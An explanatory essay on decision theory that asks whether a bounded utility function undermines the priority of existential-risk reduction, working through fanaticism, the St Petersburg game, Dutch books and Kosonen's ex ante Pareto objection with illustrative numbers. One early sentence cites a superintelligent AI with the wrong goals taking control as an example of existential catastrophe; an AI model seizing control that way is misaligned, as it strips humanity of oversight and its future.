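# Bounded utility and the priority of existential risk

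## The argument from the size of the future, and what a bound changes

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or some other permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Several philosophers, and some of the charities that follow them, hold that reducing the probability of such a catastrophe should take priority over almost any other way of doing good. They usually argue that the future could contain so many lives that even a tiny increase in the chance of reaching it outweighs a great deal of good done today. This assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of lives, without limit. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit cannot use the argument as it stands, and it is not obvious what should replace it.

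The definition goes back to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it again in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) when he set out the argument from the size of the future. Later writers have kept its two parts. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, count both premature extinction and any other irreversible outcome that is similarly bad. The second part covers cases in which people survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the examples of a world dictatorship that never ends, and of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals that takes control and preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people preserve giant pandas. The concept's boundaries remain imprecise. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that it can be defined by the expected value that a catastrophe destroys or by the potential that it destroys.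 Extinction is the clearest case, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow there.

### Astronomical stakes

The argument has three steps:

1. The future may hold vastly more welfare than the present.
2. Extinction forfeits that welfare.
3. So a tiny cut in the probability of extinction is worth more than a large benefit to people alive now.

For the first step, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If the stars' energy instead powered computers running simulated minds, he estimated that it could support about 10^38 lives per century.

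Bostrom first applied these figures to delay. Even on the biological assumption, humanity loses more than 10^13 potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. (The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry uses that phrase only for the loss from delay and suggests "astronomical stakes" for what humanity would lose by never expanding.) Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should nevertheless put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can hasten or delay settlement by years or decades at most, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that a catastrophe would destroy entirely. By his reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk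 should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

Later versions of the argument do not depend on superclusters. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use three estimates of the expected number of future lives: 10^24, which they think any reasonable person should accept as a minimum, a low figure of 10^18, and a restricted figure of 10^14 for readers who give no credence to space settlement or conscious software. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper shows that modest assumptions are enough to reach 10^14. If humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, there will be 10^17 future lives. A 0.1% chance of that gives an expected 10^14.

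Scenarios of this kind differ by so many orders of magnitude that the largest one tends to determine the total. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01% credence in biological humanity filling the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 to the expected number of lives, and that number then hardly depends on how the remaining 99.99% is distributed.

### Expected value

The third step depends on a rule for choosing under risk, which is to pick the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates the rule with two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The rule favours Charity B because it saves ten lives in expectation (0.01 × 1,000) against Charity A's one,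 even though it will probably save nobody.

The rule gives great value to tiny reductions in extinction risk. Greaves and MacAskill consider a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. If there are 10^14 lives to come, that reduction is worth a million lives saved. If there are 10^24, it is worth 10^16 lives saved, more than a million times the world's present population.

Bostrom explicitly assumes that value is aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist, and that value does not shrink merely because it lies far in the future. He adds that it is enough if a significant component of value behaves this way. On the linear view all of it does, since value is proportional to total welfare. A bounded utility function drops the first assumption entirely. Each additional happy life still makes the world better,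 but by less and less as the total grows.

Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which future people don't count and extinction is bad only for those whose lives it cuts short. If nobody alive in 2003 would live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction that year would have taken about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. He judged that reducing existential risk would then be very important without dominating everything else, comparable to reducing poverty, hunger and disease. A bound on value has a less drastic effect, because it limits how much future people can count for in total but doesn't exclude them.

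### A curve with a ceiling

A bounded utility function is a function U that rises with total welfare and never passes a fixed upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* sets out the general form under the name of bounded total utilitarianism: add up the welfare of everyone who ever exists, then apply a function that always increases but has a ceiling. Many functions fit that description. One of the simplest is

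U(x) = x / (x + K),

where x is total welfare, counted in lives of a good ordinary quality, and K is a constant that sets the scale. The ceiling is 1, and K is the amount of welfare that brings U halfway to it.

| Total welfare x | U(x) |
|---|---|
| K/1,000 | about 0.001 |
| K | 0.5 |
| 9K | 0.9 |
| 99K | 0.99 |
| 999K | 0.999 |

The first K lives supply half of all possible value, the next 8K supply another 0.4, and the 900K between the last two rows add less than a hundredth. One more life adds about 1/K at the bottom of the curve, but only a hundredth of that by 9K. Far below K the curve is almost straight, with U(x) close to x/K, so people who accept the bound rank options there in nearly the same way as people who accept the linear view. The formula as written covers totals of zero and above. Kosonen's definition of boundedness requires a lowest possible value as well as a highest,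 but whether there is a limit to how bad things can be is a separate question.

Four illustrative numbers, none of them an estimate, make the effect easier to see. Let K be 10^12 lives, which is a hundred centuries at ten billion lives per century. Let N, the future value, be 10^15 lives. This is the welfare that will exist only if humanity survives. It is ten times Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate and a tenth of the 10^16 that Greaves and Tarsney describe as a typical lower-end figure. Let b, the present benefit, be 10^6 lives saved for certain in the near term. This would cost about $4 billion at Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life saved with antimalarial bednets. B, the background value, is welfare elsewhere in space and time that present choices do not affect, such as past lives and any other civilisations. Where the calculation includes a background, B is 10^18.

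On the linear view, N is a billion times b, so giving up the million certain lives is worth it for any cut in the probability of extinction greater than one in a billion. In general, the priority ratio is the utility that extinction would destroy divided by the utility of the present benefit. Its inverse is the smallest cut in extinction probability worth giving up b for. With a linear U, the ratio is N/b, which keeps growing as N grows. Replacing 10^15 future lives with 10^24 raises the ratio from 10^9 to 10^18.

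With a bound on utility, the most extravagant scenario to which one gives any credence no longer determines the total. If K is 10^12 and nothing else exists, a future of 10^15 lives has a utility of about 0.999, and a future a billion times larger has a utility just short of 1. The larger future is worth a billion times as much on the linear view, but only about 0.1 per cent more on the bounded view.

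On the same figures, however, a bound may not reduce existential risk to the size of other problems. If the future would have brought U from near zero to 0.999, extinction forfeits nearly all the value that the scale can measure. The bound limits the value of the future, but it also limits the value of everything one might weigh against it. The question is therefore how large the priority ratio is when value has an upper limit, and whether the cuts in extinction probability that people can actually achieve are large enough to justify giving up b.

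### Small probabilities and the case of AI

The question matters in practice because of a complaint about efforts to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at no less than 0.1%, deliberately below the 1–10% they reported as typical of expert judgement at the time. They estimated that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. Together these figures imply a cut in existential risk of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Even with only 10^14 future lives, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 people, compared with 0.025 people for $100 spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that neither the 0.1% nor the one in a hundred rests on hard data.

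On the same estimate, a billion dollars has a 99.999% chance of averting no catastrophe. Spent on bednets at a constant cost per life, that money would save 250,000 people. At this rate, a single donor's gift of $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. To critics this resembles "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that its expected value is high even though the man barely believes the promise. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour constructs a version in which the mugger's pitch draws on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

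Some replies dispute the resemblance. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely guard or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Greaves and MacAskill note that driving 500 miles carries about that chance of death, and few would call it fanatical to wear a seat belt on such a drive. They are less confident about the case of a lone donor. Thornley (2026) likewise argues, in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, that what matters is the probability that one's own effort makes the difference, which can be minuscule even when the overall risk of disaster is high.

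Bounding utility is a different kind of answer because it leaves the probabilities unchanged and limits how much utility an outcome can have. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation. They add that its expected utility is probably higher too, unless utility is a very non-linear function of lives saved, as it is on the curve above. With K at 10^12 and no other welfare in existence, saving a thousand lives has a utility of about 10^-9. The gamble offers a utility of almost 1 at a probability of 10^-12, so its expected utility is about 10^-12, a thousandth of the utility of the certain rescue.

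But the result in such cases depends on how high the bound is. Kosonen warns that a very high bound can still produce verdicts that look fanatical. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. If K were 10^24 in the example above, both outcomes would lie on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the gamble would again win by a factor of about a thousand. Whether the case for reducing AI risk needs unlimited value therefore has to be calculated, and the answer depends on the inputs.

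Working out what a bound changes involves several choices, and their order matters because each determines what the next is about. The first is whether to bound value at all, and the second is whether the bound applies to everything in the universe or only to the difference humanity makes. The next are how high the bound is and how much value exists elsewhere, both of which are uncertain. Value might also level off because new lives repeat old ones, in which case the limit depends on the variety of lives rather than their number. Futures worse than extinction also have to be assigned a value, as does a catastrophe caused by AI, which might leave behind a great deal of value or none. The remaining questions are how survival compares with other aims, such as a better future or an earlier one, and how to act while unsure whether value is bounded.

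## Deciding whether value should be bounded

The main reason for bounding value is to avoid fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a great enough good is better than any sure good. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds two ideas in that view, one about value (some outcomes are enormously good) and one about risk (a tiny chance of such an outcome can be worth a large sacrifice). People can therefore reject fanaticism by holding that value levels off, so that a vast future is only slightly better than a large one. Or they can hold that value grows without limit, but that anyone choosing under risk should maximise the expectation of a utility that levels off. The arithmetic is the same because in both cases they maximise the expectation of a bounded function U.

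### The threshold

Suppose U has an upper limit M, and some sure outcome has utility V. A gamble that succeeds with probability p and otherwise yields nothing has expected utility below p × M, however large the prize. The sure outcome is therefore better than any gamble whose chance of success is below V/M. On the curve U(x) = x/(x+K), the limit is 1, so the threshold for a sure outcome of x lives is U(x).

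With K at 10^12 and no other welfare, saving a million people for certain has a utility of about one in a million, so no gamble with a smaller chance of success can be better. The threshold is lower when the certain option saves fewer people, and for one person it is about one in a trillion. Someone who accepts the bound will therefore still take some gambles with very small chances of success if the alternative does little enough good.

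Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, for people who maximise expected value, fanaticism and unlimited value are equivalent. They also look for ways to avoid fanaticism without a bound. Ordinary risk aversion is not enough, since utility can rise ever more slowly without having a ceiling, as a logarithm does. Another method is to ignore the most extreme outcomes of a gamble, those in the top and bottom tails of its probability distribution, except to break ties. This avoids fanaticism but makes the cut-off absurdly important, because a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

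### Problems with unlimited utility

The best-known difficulty is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss: two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one life to the expected total, and there are infinitely many of them, so on the linear view the game is better than any finite number of lives. But every possible prize is finite, so a player who has won would always swap the winnings for a new game, however large they were. On the bounded curve the game has a finite value, and with K at 10^12 it is about as good as saving 39 people for certain.

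Beckstead and Thomas show that the trouble doesn't depend on expected utility. Any fanatic must think some prize x₁ is so good that a 1/2 chance of it beats a sure x₀, some x₂ is so good that a 1/4 chance of it beats a sure x₁, and so on. The fanatic must then think that a game that pays each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is better than each of its outcomes. Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible but spend nearly everything looking for it when they could have built a utopia.

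The philosopher Vann McGee proved that someone with unbounded utility can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a blog post defending bounded utility, outlines his proof, which can be illustrated with a coin tossed until it first lands tails.

- Bet 1 loses 1 unit of utility if tails comes on the first toss and wins 6 if it comes on the second.
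- Bet 2 loses 7 if tails comes on the second toss and wins 22 if it comes on the third.
- Bet 3 loses 23 if tails comes on the third toss and wins 62 if it comes on the fourth.

Every bet in the sequence has an expected gain of exactly 1. But if the first tails comes on the second toss, the player wins 6 on one bet and loses 7 on another, and if it comes on the third, the player wins 22 and loses 23. Anyone who accepts the whole sequence loses 1 overall, whenever the first tails comes. To keep the bets attractive, the bookmaker needs prizes that grow without limit, which is impossible if utility is bounded.

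Christiano assumes even less in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, requiring neither a utility function nor transitive preferences. His argument uses outcomes O₀, O₁, O₂ and so on, each so much better than the one before that a coin flip between it and O₀ is better than getting the previous outcome for certain. Suppose a lottery gives O₀ with probability 1/2, O₁ with probability 1/4, O₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. If we replace each outcome with a coin flip between O₀ and the next outcome in the sequence, every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better. But the new lottery still gives O₀ with probability 1/2, O₁ with 1/4, O₂ with 1/8, and so on, so it is the same lottery and can't be better than itself.

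All these results involve infinitely many outcomes or bets. One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares McGee's argument to regrouping the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 …, which can be made to add up to plus or minus infinity, though nobody concludes that there must be a largest integer. Others observe that unlimited utility causes no problem if very large outcomes are improbable enough. If each planet is worth one unit and the probability of exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ, utility has no ceiling but its expected value is only 2. This is probably the best defence of unlimited utility, but it depends on the actual probabilities. Christiano replies in the comments on his post that his own beliefs about the number of happy people already behave like a St Petersburg game.

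### When the future's expected value is undefined

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) offers a model on which something similar is true of everybody's beliefs. He starts from three claims that many longtermists accept: a life's value doesn't depend on when or where someone lives it, the better outcome is the one with the larger total, and the better option is the one with the higher expected total. He then considers a date so remote that present evidence gives no specific guidance about what happens after it. By then life may exist in clusters that the expansion of the universe carries too far apart to affect one another. In each period a cluster may die out or found a new one, and he assumes that founding a new one is at least as likely as dying out. Most such families of clusters die out sooner or later, but a few grow to enormous size first, so the probability of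 very large totals falls off slowly.

For simplicity Wilkinson replaces the model with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. Negative values are possible because the future might be bad overall. To find the expected value, one multiplies each v by its density and adds up the results. For large v the product shrinks only as fast as 1/√v, so the good half of the distribution adds up to infinity and the bad half to minus infinity. Their sum is undefined, even though no outcome in the game is infinite.

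Any credence above zero in such a model makes the expected value of every option undefined. Wilkinson gives the example of choosing between Sugar Puffs and Frosties for breakfast. Both lead to the same prospects for the distant future, yet expected value theory can't rank them as equally good. Nor can it rank saving a child above doing nothing, or a lower risk of extinction above a higher one. Wilkinson argues that we don't know that growth on this scale is physically impossible, and that even a small probability of it is enough to cause the problem.

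An upper bound on U solves this problem for any distribution, provided that U also has a lower bound, because an average of numbers between two fixed limits must lie between them too. Wilkinson discusses a broader family of remedies that includes this one, utility functions that flatten out for very good and very bad outcomes. His example is a square root, which isn't quite flat enough for the formula above. The square root of v times the density of v shrinks only as 1/v, and the sum of those products still grows without limit.

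He doesn't adopt the remedy, mainly because he thinks he doesn't need it. His alternative, Invariant Value Theory, cuts an equal sliver of probability off each end of the distribution, takes the expected value of what remains, and lets the slivers shrink to zero. In the Aquila game the two halves cancel at every stage, so the answer is zero. An extended version can rank all his test cases, including those where the options differ in the chance of extinction. He also objects to the remedy itself. Defenders of risk aversion usually appeal to a person's own attitude to risk, but the remedy would require everyone to adopt the same one. It also seems wrong to choose an attitude to risk because it makes a difficult case manageable, when one could choose it by looking at simple cases where intuitions are clear. And several theorems favour risk neutrality. The objections about attitudes to risk have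 less force against anyone who thinks goodness itself levels off, but they still need a reason to think so.

One drawback of Invariant Value Theory is that it violates the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Startlingly, it also implies that if the future is more likely to be good than bad in the way the model describes, any increase in the probability of survival, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now, even saving a trillion lives. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this consequence. He grants that more complicated models of the future might defeat his theory too and revive the case for risk sensitivity. As it stands, his theory keeps value unlimited but gives absolute priority to reducing existential risk, whereas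 with a bound one can still compare the future with the present benefit b.

### The stepwise argument

The most powerful argument against a bound uses a chain of small trades. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and continues in this way, with each trade multiplying the prize by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Each trade looks good. After 50,000 of them, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

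A Global Priorities Institute summary retells the story with lives saved instead of years lived. Refusing a trade is then harder to defend, because each trade multiplies the expected number of people saved by almost ten.

There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept that each trade is an improvement and that a series of improvements ends in something better, so the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second is timidity, the view that at some point a tiny cut in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The third is to accept every trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this option and don't favour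 it, though they think it fair to take their paradox as some evidence for it.

A bounded utility function makes people timid, and the standard curve shows where. Someone whose ticket is worth x lives should accept the next tenfold step if 0.999 × U(10x) is greater than U(x). (The probability that the current ticket works multiplies both sides, so it drops out.) Substituting the formula for U gives

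0.999 × 10(x + K) > 10x + K,

which holds as long as x is less than 899K. Beyond that point, multiplying the prize by ten isn't worth a 0.1% cut in its probability. Someone at 999K or above should refuse every possible increase at that price, because U(x) is then at least 0.999 and even a perfect prize would have an expected utility of only 0.999. With K at 10^12, the chain goes as follows.

| Trades made | Lives at stake | Probability | Expected utility |
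|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10^12 | 0.9881 | 0.4940 |
| 13 | 10^13 | 0.9871 | 0.8973 |
| 14 | 10^14 | 0.9861 | 0.9763 |
| 15 | 10^15 | 0.9851 | 0.9841 |
| 16 | 10^16 | 0.9841 | 0.9840 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.3677 | 0.3677 |

The best place to stop is after 15 trades, with a 98.5% chance of 10^15 lives. Stopping there seems sensible, and far better than near-certain death, but it means turning down 10^16 lives, or even 10^1,000, to avoid a further 0.1% cut in the probability of success. The sixteenth trade would multiply the expected number of lives by nearly ten and lower expected utility by only about one part in ten thousand.

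### Accepting fanaticism

Fanatics can say that they only take every trade that looks good, and that intuition is a poor guide to where the chain of trades ends. Beckstead and Thomas mention two reasons to distrust intuition here. People can't picture such numbers, and although the example rules out a trick or an error, in real life anyone offered a tiny chance of something immense should suspect one.

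They also give an argument meant to make timidity harder to accept. It starts with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. The first change gives the plan a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The second raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change multiplies the larger number by ten and saves one person fewer in the 0.1% case. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepts every change must prefer this to the original plan, and a similar series can start at whatever point someone with a timid view would begin refusing such changes. On the curve with K at 10^12, a person should make 23 of the changes and refuse the next. That person would turn down a 9.9% chance of saving 10^27 people in favour of the same chance of saving 10^26, to avoid a 0.1% chance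 of saving 976 people instead of 977.

A bounded theorist can reply that such refusals follow from what a bound means. At 10^26 lives almost nothing is left to gain, so very small losses elsewhere can matter more. The example is uncomfortable because most people feel that the extra lives are worth far more than that. In the discussion below his post, Christiano quotes someone who, in an older reply to McGee, claims to love life without limit and insists that the utility function is "not up for grabs". If someone does value life in that way, a paradox is no reason to stop. In the post itself, Christiano partly concedes this point. He thinks that rejecting unlimited utility is by far the easiest way out, but adds that doing so is a statement about our preferences, which we may not be free to change.

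Russell gives the bounded theorist a better reply. He shows that fanaticism conflicts with a principle its defenders have used to support it. The principle is that if A would be no better than B whatever one learned about some question, then A is no better than B now. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg games, and one has slightly larger prizes. Fanatics must prefer that one. But once they learn what it paid, whatever the amount, they would rather have the other game, still unplayed, because they consider it better than any finite sum. The principle therefore implies that the game with larger prizes is no better now. Restricted versions of the principle support fanaticism, however, and Russell says he doesn't know which side is right.

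The positive arguments for a bound are thinner. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on its author's introspection: when he or she imagines a utopia, each further improvement seems to add less, and the whole seems to approach an optimum. Somebody who cared only about the number of paper clips would not experience this, because each extra paper clip would be as good as the last. Readers who don't share the feeling have little reason to be persuaded by it, although others have argued that new lives add less once they begin to repeat old ones. One critic of the post argues that if the limit is within reach, the view looks like ordinary insensitivity to large numbers, and if the limit is unimaginably far away, it makes no practical difference.

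The case for a bound therefore rests mostly on the problems with the alternatives. Unlimited utility conflicts with principles that are very hard to give up, which seems worse than the hard-to-believe verdicts that follow from a bound. But this doesn't settle the matter. Beckstead and Thomas find all the options unpalatable, and they also object that timid people must let welfare in distant galaxies affect their choices here, which matters a great deal if the universe contains a lot of welfare.

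### Caution near the limit

In choices about the future, timidity permits gambles with very little chance of success when little is at stake, but forbids even slight risks when a great deal is. Someone who is sure of x lives will accept a gamble that could leave them with nothing only if its chance of success is greater than U(x). However large the prize, the risk of ending up with nothing must therefore be below 1 − U(x), or K/(x+K). That limit is 50% at K lives, 10% at 9K, 1% at 99K and 0.1% at 999K.

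Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the extreme case with a coin toss. One option gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the upper limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra 70 orders of magnitude of happy life, and the first option is better.

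In the running example, a surviving humanity would have 10^15 lives, or 1,000K. If that future were otherwise secure, then on the bounded view even making it a billion times larger would not be worth an extra 0.1% risk of extinction. On the linear view, making it just over 0.1% larger would be enough to justify that risk.

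## Deciding what the bound applies to

The phrase "bounded utility" is ambiguous in two ways. It could mean that goodness itself levels off or that only the utility guiding risky choices does, but this distinction doesn't affect the numbers in the running example. The limit could also apply to everything in the universe or only to what humanity or a single agent adds to it, and this choice changes the priority ratio a thousandfold.

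### Goodness or utility

On the curve with K at 10^12, a future with 10^12 lives has a utility of 0.5 and one with 10^15 lives has a utility of 0.999. Someone who thinks goodness levels off will say that the larger future is about twice as good as the smaller one, measured from extinction. Someone who thinks goodness is unlimited can say that it is a thousand times as good, but that nobody should risk extinction for it at much worse than even odds. Nobody could tell from their choices which view they held. Both will risk the smaller future for the larger one only if the chance of success is above 50.05%, and they also agree when there is no risk, because U always rises with total welfare and so ranks outcomes in the same order as the total.

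They would describe extinction differently, though. If goodness levels off, losing a future of 10^15 lives is about as bad as losing one of 10^24. If only utility levels off, the second loss is a billion times as bad, though it justifies hardly any more caution in advance.

Russell warns that this distinction isn't always available. It requires a scale of goodness that doesn't depend on how one trades off risks, and only some theories supply one. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define value through gambles instead. They count an ideal future as more than twice as good as another future if a gamble with equal chances of the ideal future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. Value is then the same thing as utility, so a bound on one is a bound on the other. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes a similar suggestion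 by the philosopher John Broome about a single person's good. Broome proposed that calling two differences in good equal may mean only that they count equally when weighed against each other. People who accept an independent scale and think goodness itself levels off have to explain why a later happy life improves the world less than an earlier one when both are equally good for the people who live them.

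On either reading, the curve must apply to each possible outcome before averaging. Kosonen considers a theory that instead calculates an option's expected total welfare first and then applies the curve. Since U rises with the total, this theory ranks options with finite expected totals exactly as the linear view does, including long shots. Limiting how much one person's life can be worth isn't enough either, because the number of people could still grow without limit.

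### The universe or the difference

Let x be the welfare that a choice adds to the background value B. A universe-wide bound applies the curve to total welfare, so an outcome's utility is U(B + x). A difference-making bound applies the curve only to x, so the utility is U(x). The two are identical if nothing else exists, but with B at 10^18, they give very different results for the future of 10^15 lives and the present benefit of 10^6.

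| Bound | Utility lost through extinction | Utility of the present benefit | Priority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-making, U(x) | 0.999 | 10^-6 | about 1 million |
| Universe-wide, U(B + x) − U(B) | about 10^-9 | about 10^-18 | about 1 billion |

With the difference-making bound, giving up a million lives that would certainly be saved is justified only by a cut in extinction probability of about one in a million. With the universe-wide bound, a cut of one in a billion is enough, which is almost exactly the threshold on the linear view, because human choices affect such a small part of the utility curve's range that the curve is nearly straight there.

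Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the universe-wide bound the more natural of the two. They compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. People who bound the difference care about what happens inside the bubble, however many other bubbles there are. This view is attractive because distant galaxies no longer affect what one should do on Earth. Beckstead and Thomas objected to timidity partly because it lets them do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think views that bound the difference face serious problems.

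### Overruling everyone's prospects

Kosonen raises the main objection to a universe-wide bound. It applies to anyone who adds up people's welfare and then puts the total through a bounded function. She proves that they must sometimes violate a principle called ex ante Pareto. According to this principle, if one option gives everyone prospects at least as good as another does, and gives someone better prospects, then it is better overall. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome.)

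Her central case, with illustrative numbers added, is a choice facing a woman called Alice. Alice can have one good life's worth of welfare for certain, or toss a coin and have 2 on heads and 0.5 on tails. The toss gives her 1.25 on average, so it is better for her if risk itself doesn't harm her. If she were the only person in existence, the toss would also be better overall, because U is almost linear at such small totals.

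Now suppose that, whatever Alice chooses, a trillion other people will have good lives if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, their lives will be neutral and add nothing to the total. On heads, the total is already at K, where extra welfare counts a quarter as much as it does near zero. Alice's possible gain of 1 therefore counts as 0.25, while her possible loss of 0.5 counts in full. The certain option is now better overall, although the toss is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

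The problem remains even if risk is bad for Alice. With nine trillion other people, her gain on heads would count for only a hundredth, and Kosonen shows that as long as the toss is at all better for Alice, a large enough number of other people will reverse the overall verdict. Her general proof starts with a gamble that gives Alice an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount. If that gamble isn't bad for her, ex ante Pareto implies that it isn't bad overall, whatever the total welfare of everyone else. Each further step of that size up the scale must then add at least as much utility as the step before, so utility has no upper limit. If the gamble is bad for her, the same reasoning applied downwards shows that utility has no lower limit. A utility function with both limits must therefore violate ex ante Pareto.

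In a larger version of another of her examples, a bounded utility function can favor a plan that gives everyone a lower chance of a good life. There are two groups of a trillion people each. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides which group has good lives, and the other has neutral ones. Under the second, there is a 60% chance that both groups have good lives and a 40% chance that neither does. Each person has a 50% chance of a good life under the first plan and a 60% chance under the second. But if no other welfare exists, the first plan has a utility of U(10^12), which is 0.5, and the second has an expected utility of 0.6 × U(2 × 10^12), which is 0.4.

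Someone who accepts the bound can reply that the first plan guarantees a trillion good lives, and that looking at each person's prospects separately leaves this out. How convincing this reply is depends on whether one thinks a world with nothing good in it is a special kind of loss. People who fear extinction more than they value an even larger population may well think it is.

The reply is a problem for utilitarians because it conflicts with a theorem that many regard as one of the best arguments for their view. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person's good and the overall good both obey expected utility theory, and ex ante Pareto holds, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Kosonen points out that anyone who bounds total welfare has to reject one of the theorem's premises.

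Still, the alternatives also have problems. Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities violates ex ante Pareto as well, so she doesn't count the violation as a reason to prefer ignoring them to bounding utility. Average utilitarianism can avoid the violation if each person's utility is bounded, but it implies that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Leaving utility unbounded leads back to fanaticism.

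How much the objection matters in practice depends on B. If B is fixed at 10^18, the universe-wide bound favours the second plan, which the two trillion people would prefer, because adding a few trillion lives barely changes the position on the curve. The difference-making bound does not depend on B, so it still favours the first plan. Kosonen's argument is therefore at least as much of a problem for people who bound the difference as for people who bound the value of the whole universe.

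### Preferring a worse prospect for the world

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) raises a further objection to bounding the difference. It discusses agents who are averse to risk in the good they themselves do, and U(x) makes people averse in this way because it counts each additional life for less. In one example, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She thinks preventing extinction is extraordinarily valuable, but her gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing it. She supports a global health charity instead, because she doesn't want to risk achieving nothing. Aversion to risk in how the world turns out wouldn't give her the same reason, and it could strengthen the case for guarding against catastrophe.

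Greaves and colleagues argue that preferences like Evie's aren't purely benevolent, because they can violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher probability of reaching some level. In a version of their example with lives counted in trillions, a coin toss determines how much welfare exists if the agent does nothing. The table gives the total for each option.

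| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Steady project | 2 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1 | 3 |

Both the steady project and the gamble guarantee at least 1 trillion lives. Each also gives an even chance of at least 2 trillion, but only the gamble gives any chance of 3 trillion. The gamble therefore dominates the steady project, and anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose it.

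But the steady project adds 1 trillion lives whichever way the coin lands, while the gamble adds nothing on heads and 3 trillion on tails. With K at 10^12, a difference-making bound gives the steady project a utility of 0.5 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.375. A larger prize can't reverse the ranking, because half of a utility below 1 is always less than 0.5. With a square-root curve, which Greaves and colleagues use as an illustration, the gamble would rank higher once its prize passed 4 trillion. A difference-making bound can therefore recommend the prospect that is worse for the world, however much worse it is. This happens only when the background is uncertain, because a difference-making bound respects stochastic dominance if B is a known constant.

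Difference-makers can also make choices that together lead to a worse outcome. Greaves and colleagues imagine two, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Suppose the safe project saves 1 trillion lives, and the risky one saves either 4 trillion or none, with equal probability. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them would succeed. For each agent, the safe project has a utility of 0.5 and the risky one has an expected utility of 0.4, so both choose the safe project and together they save 2 trillion lives. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved 4 trillion for certain.

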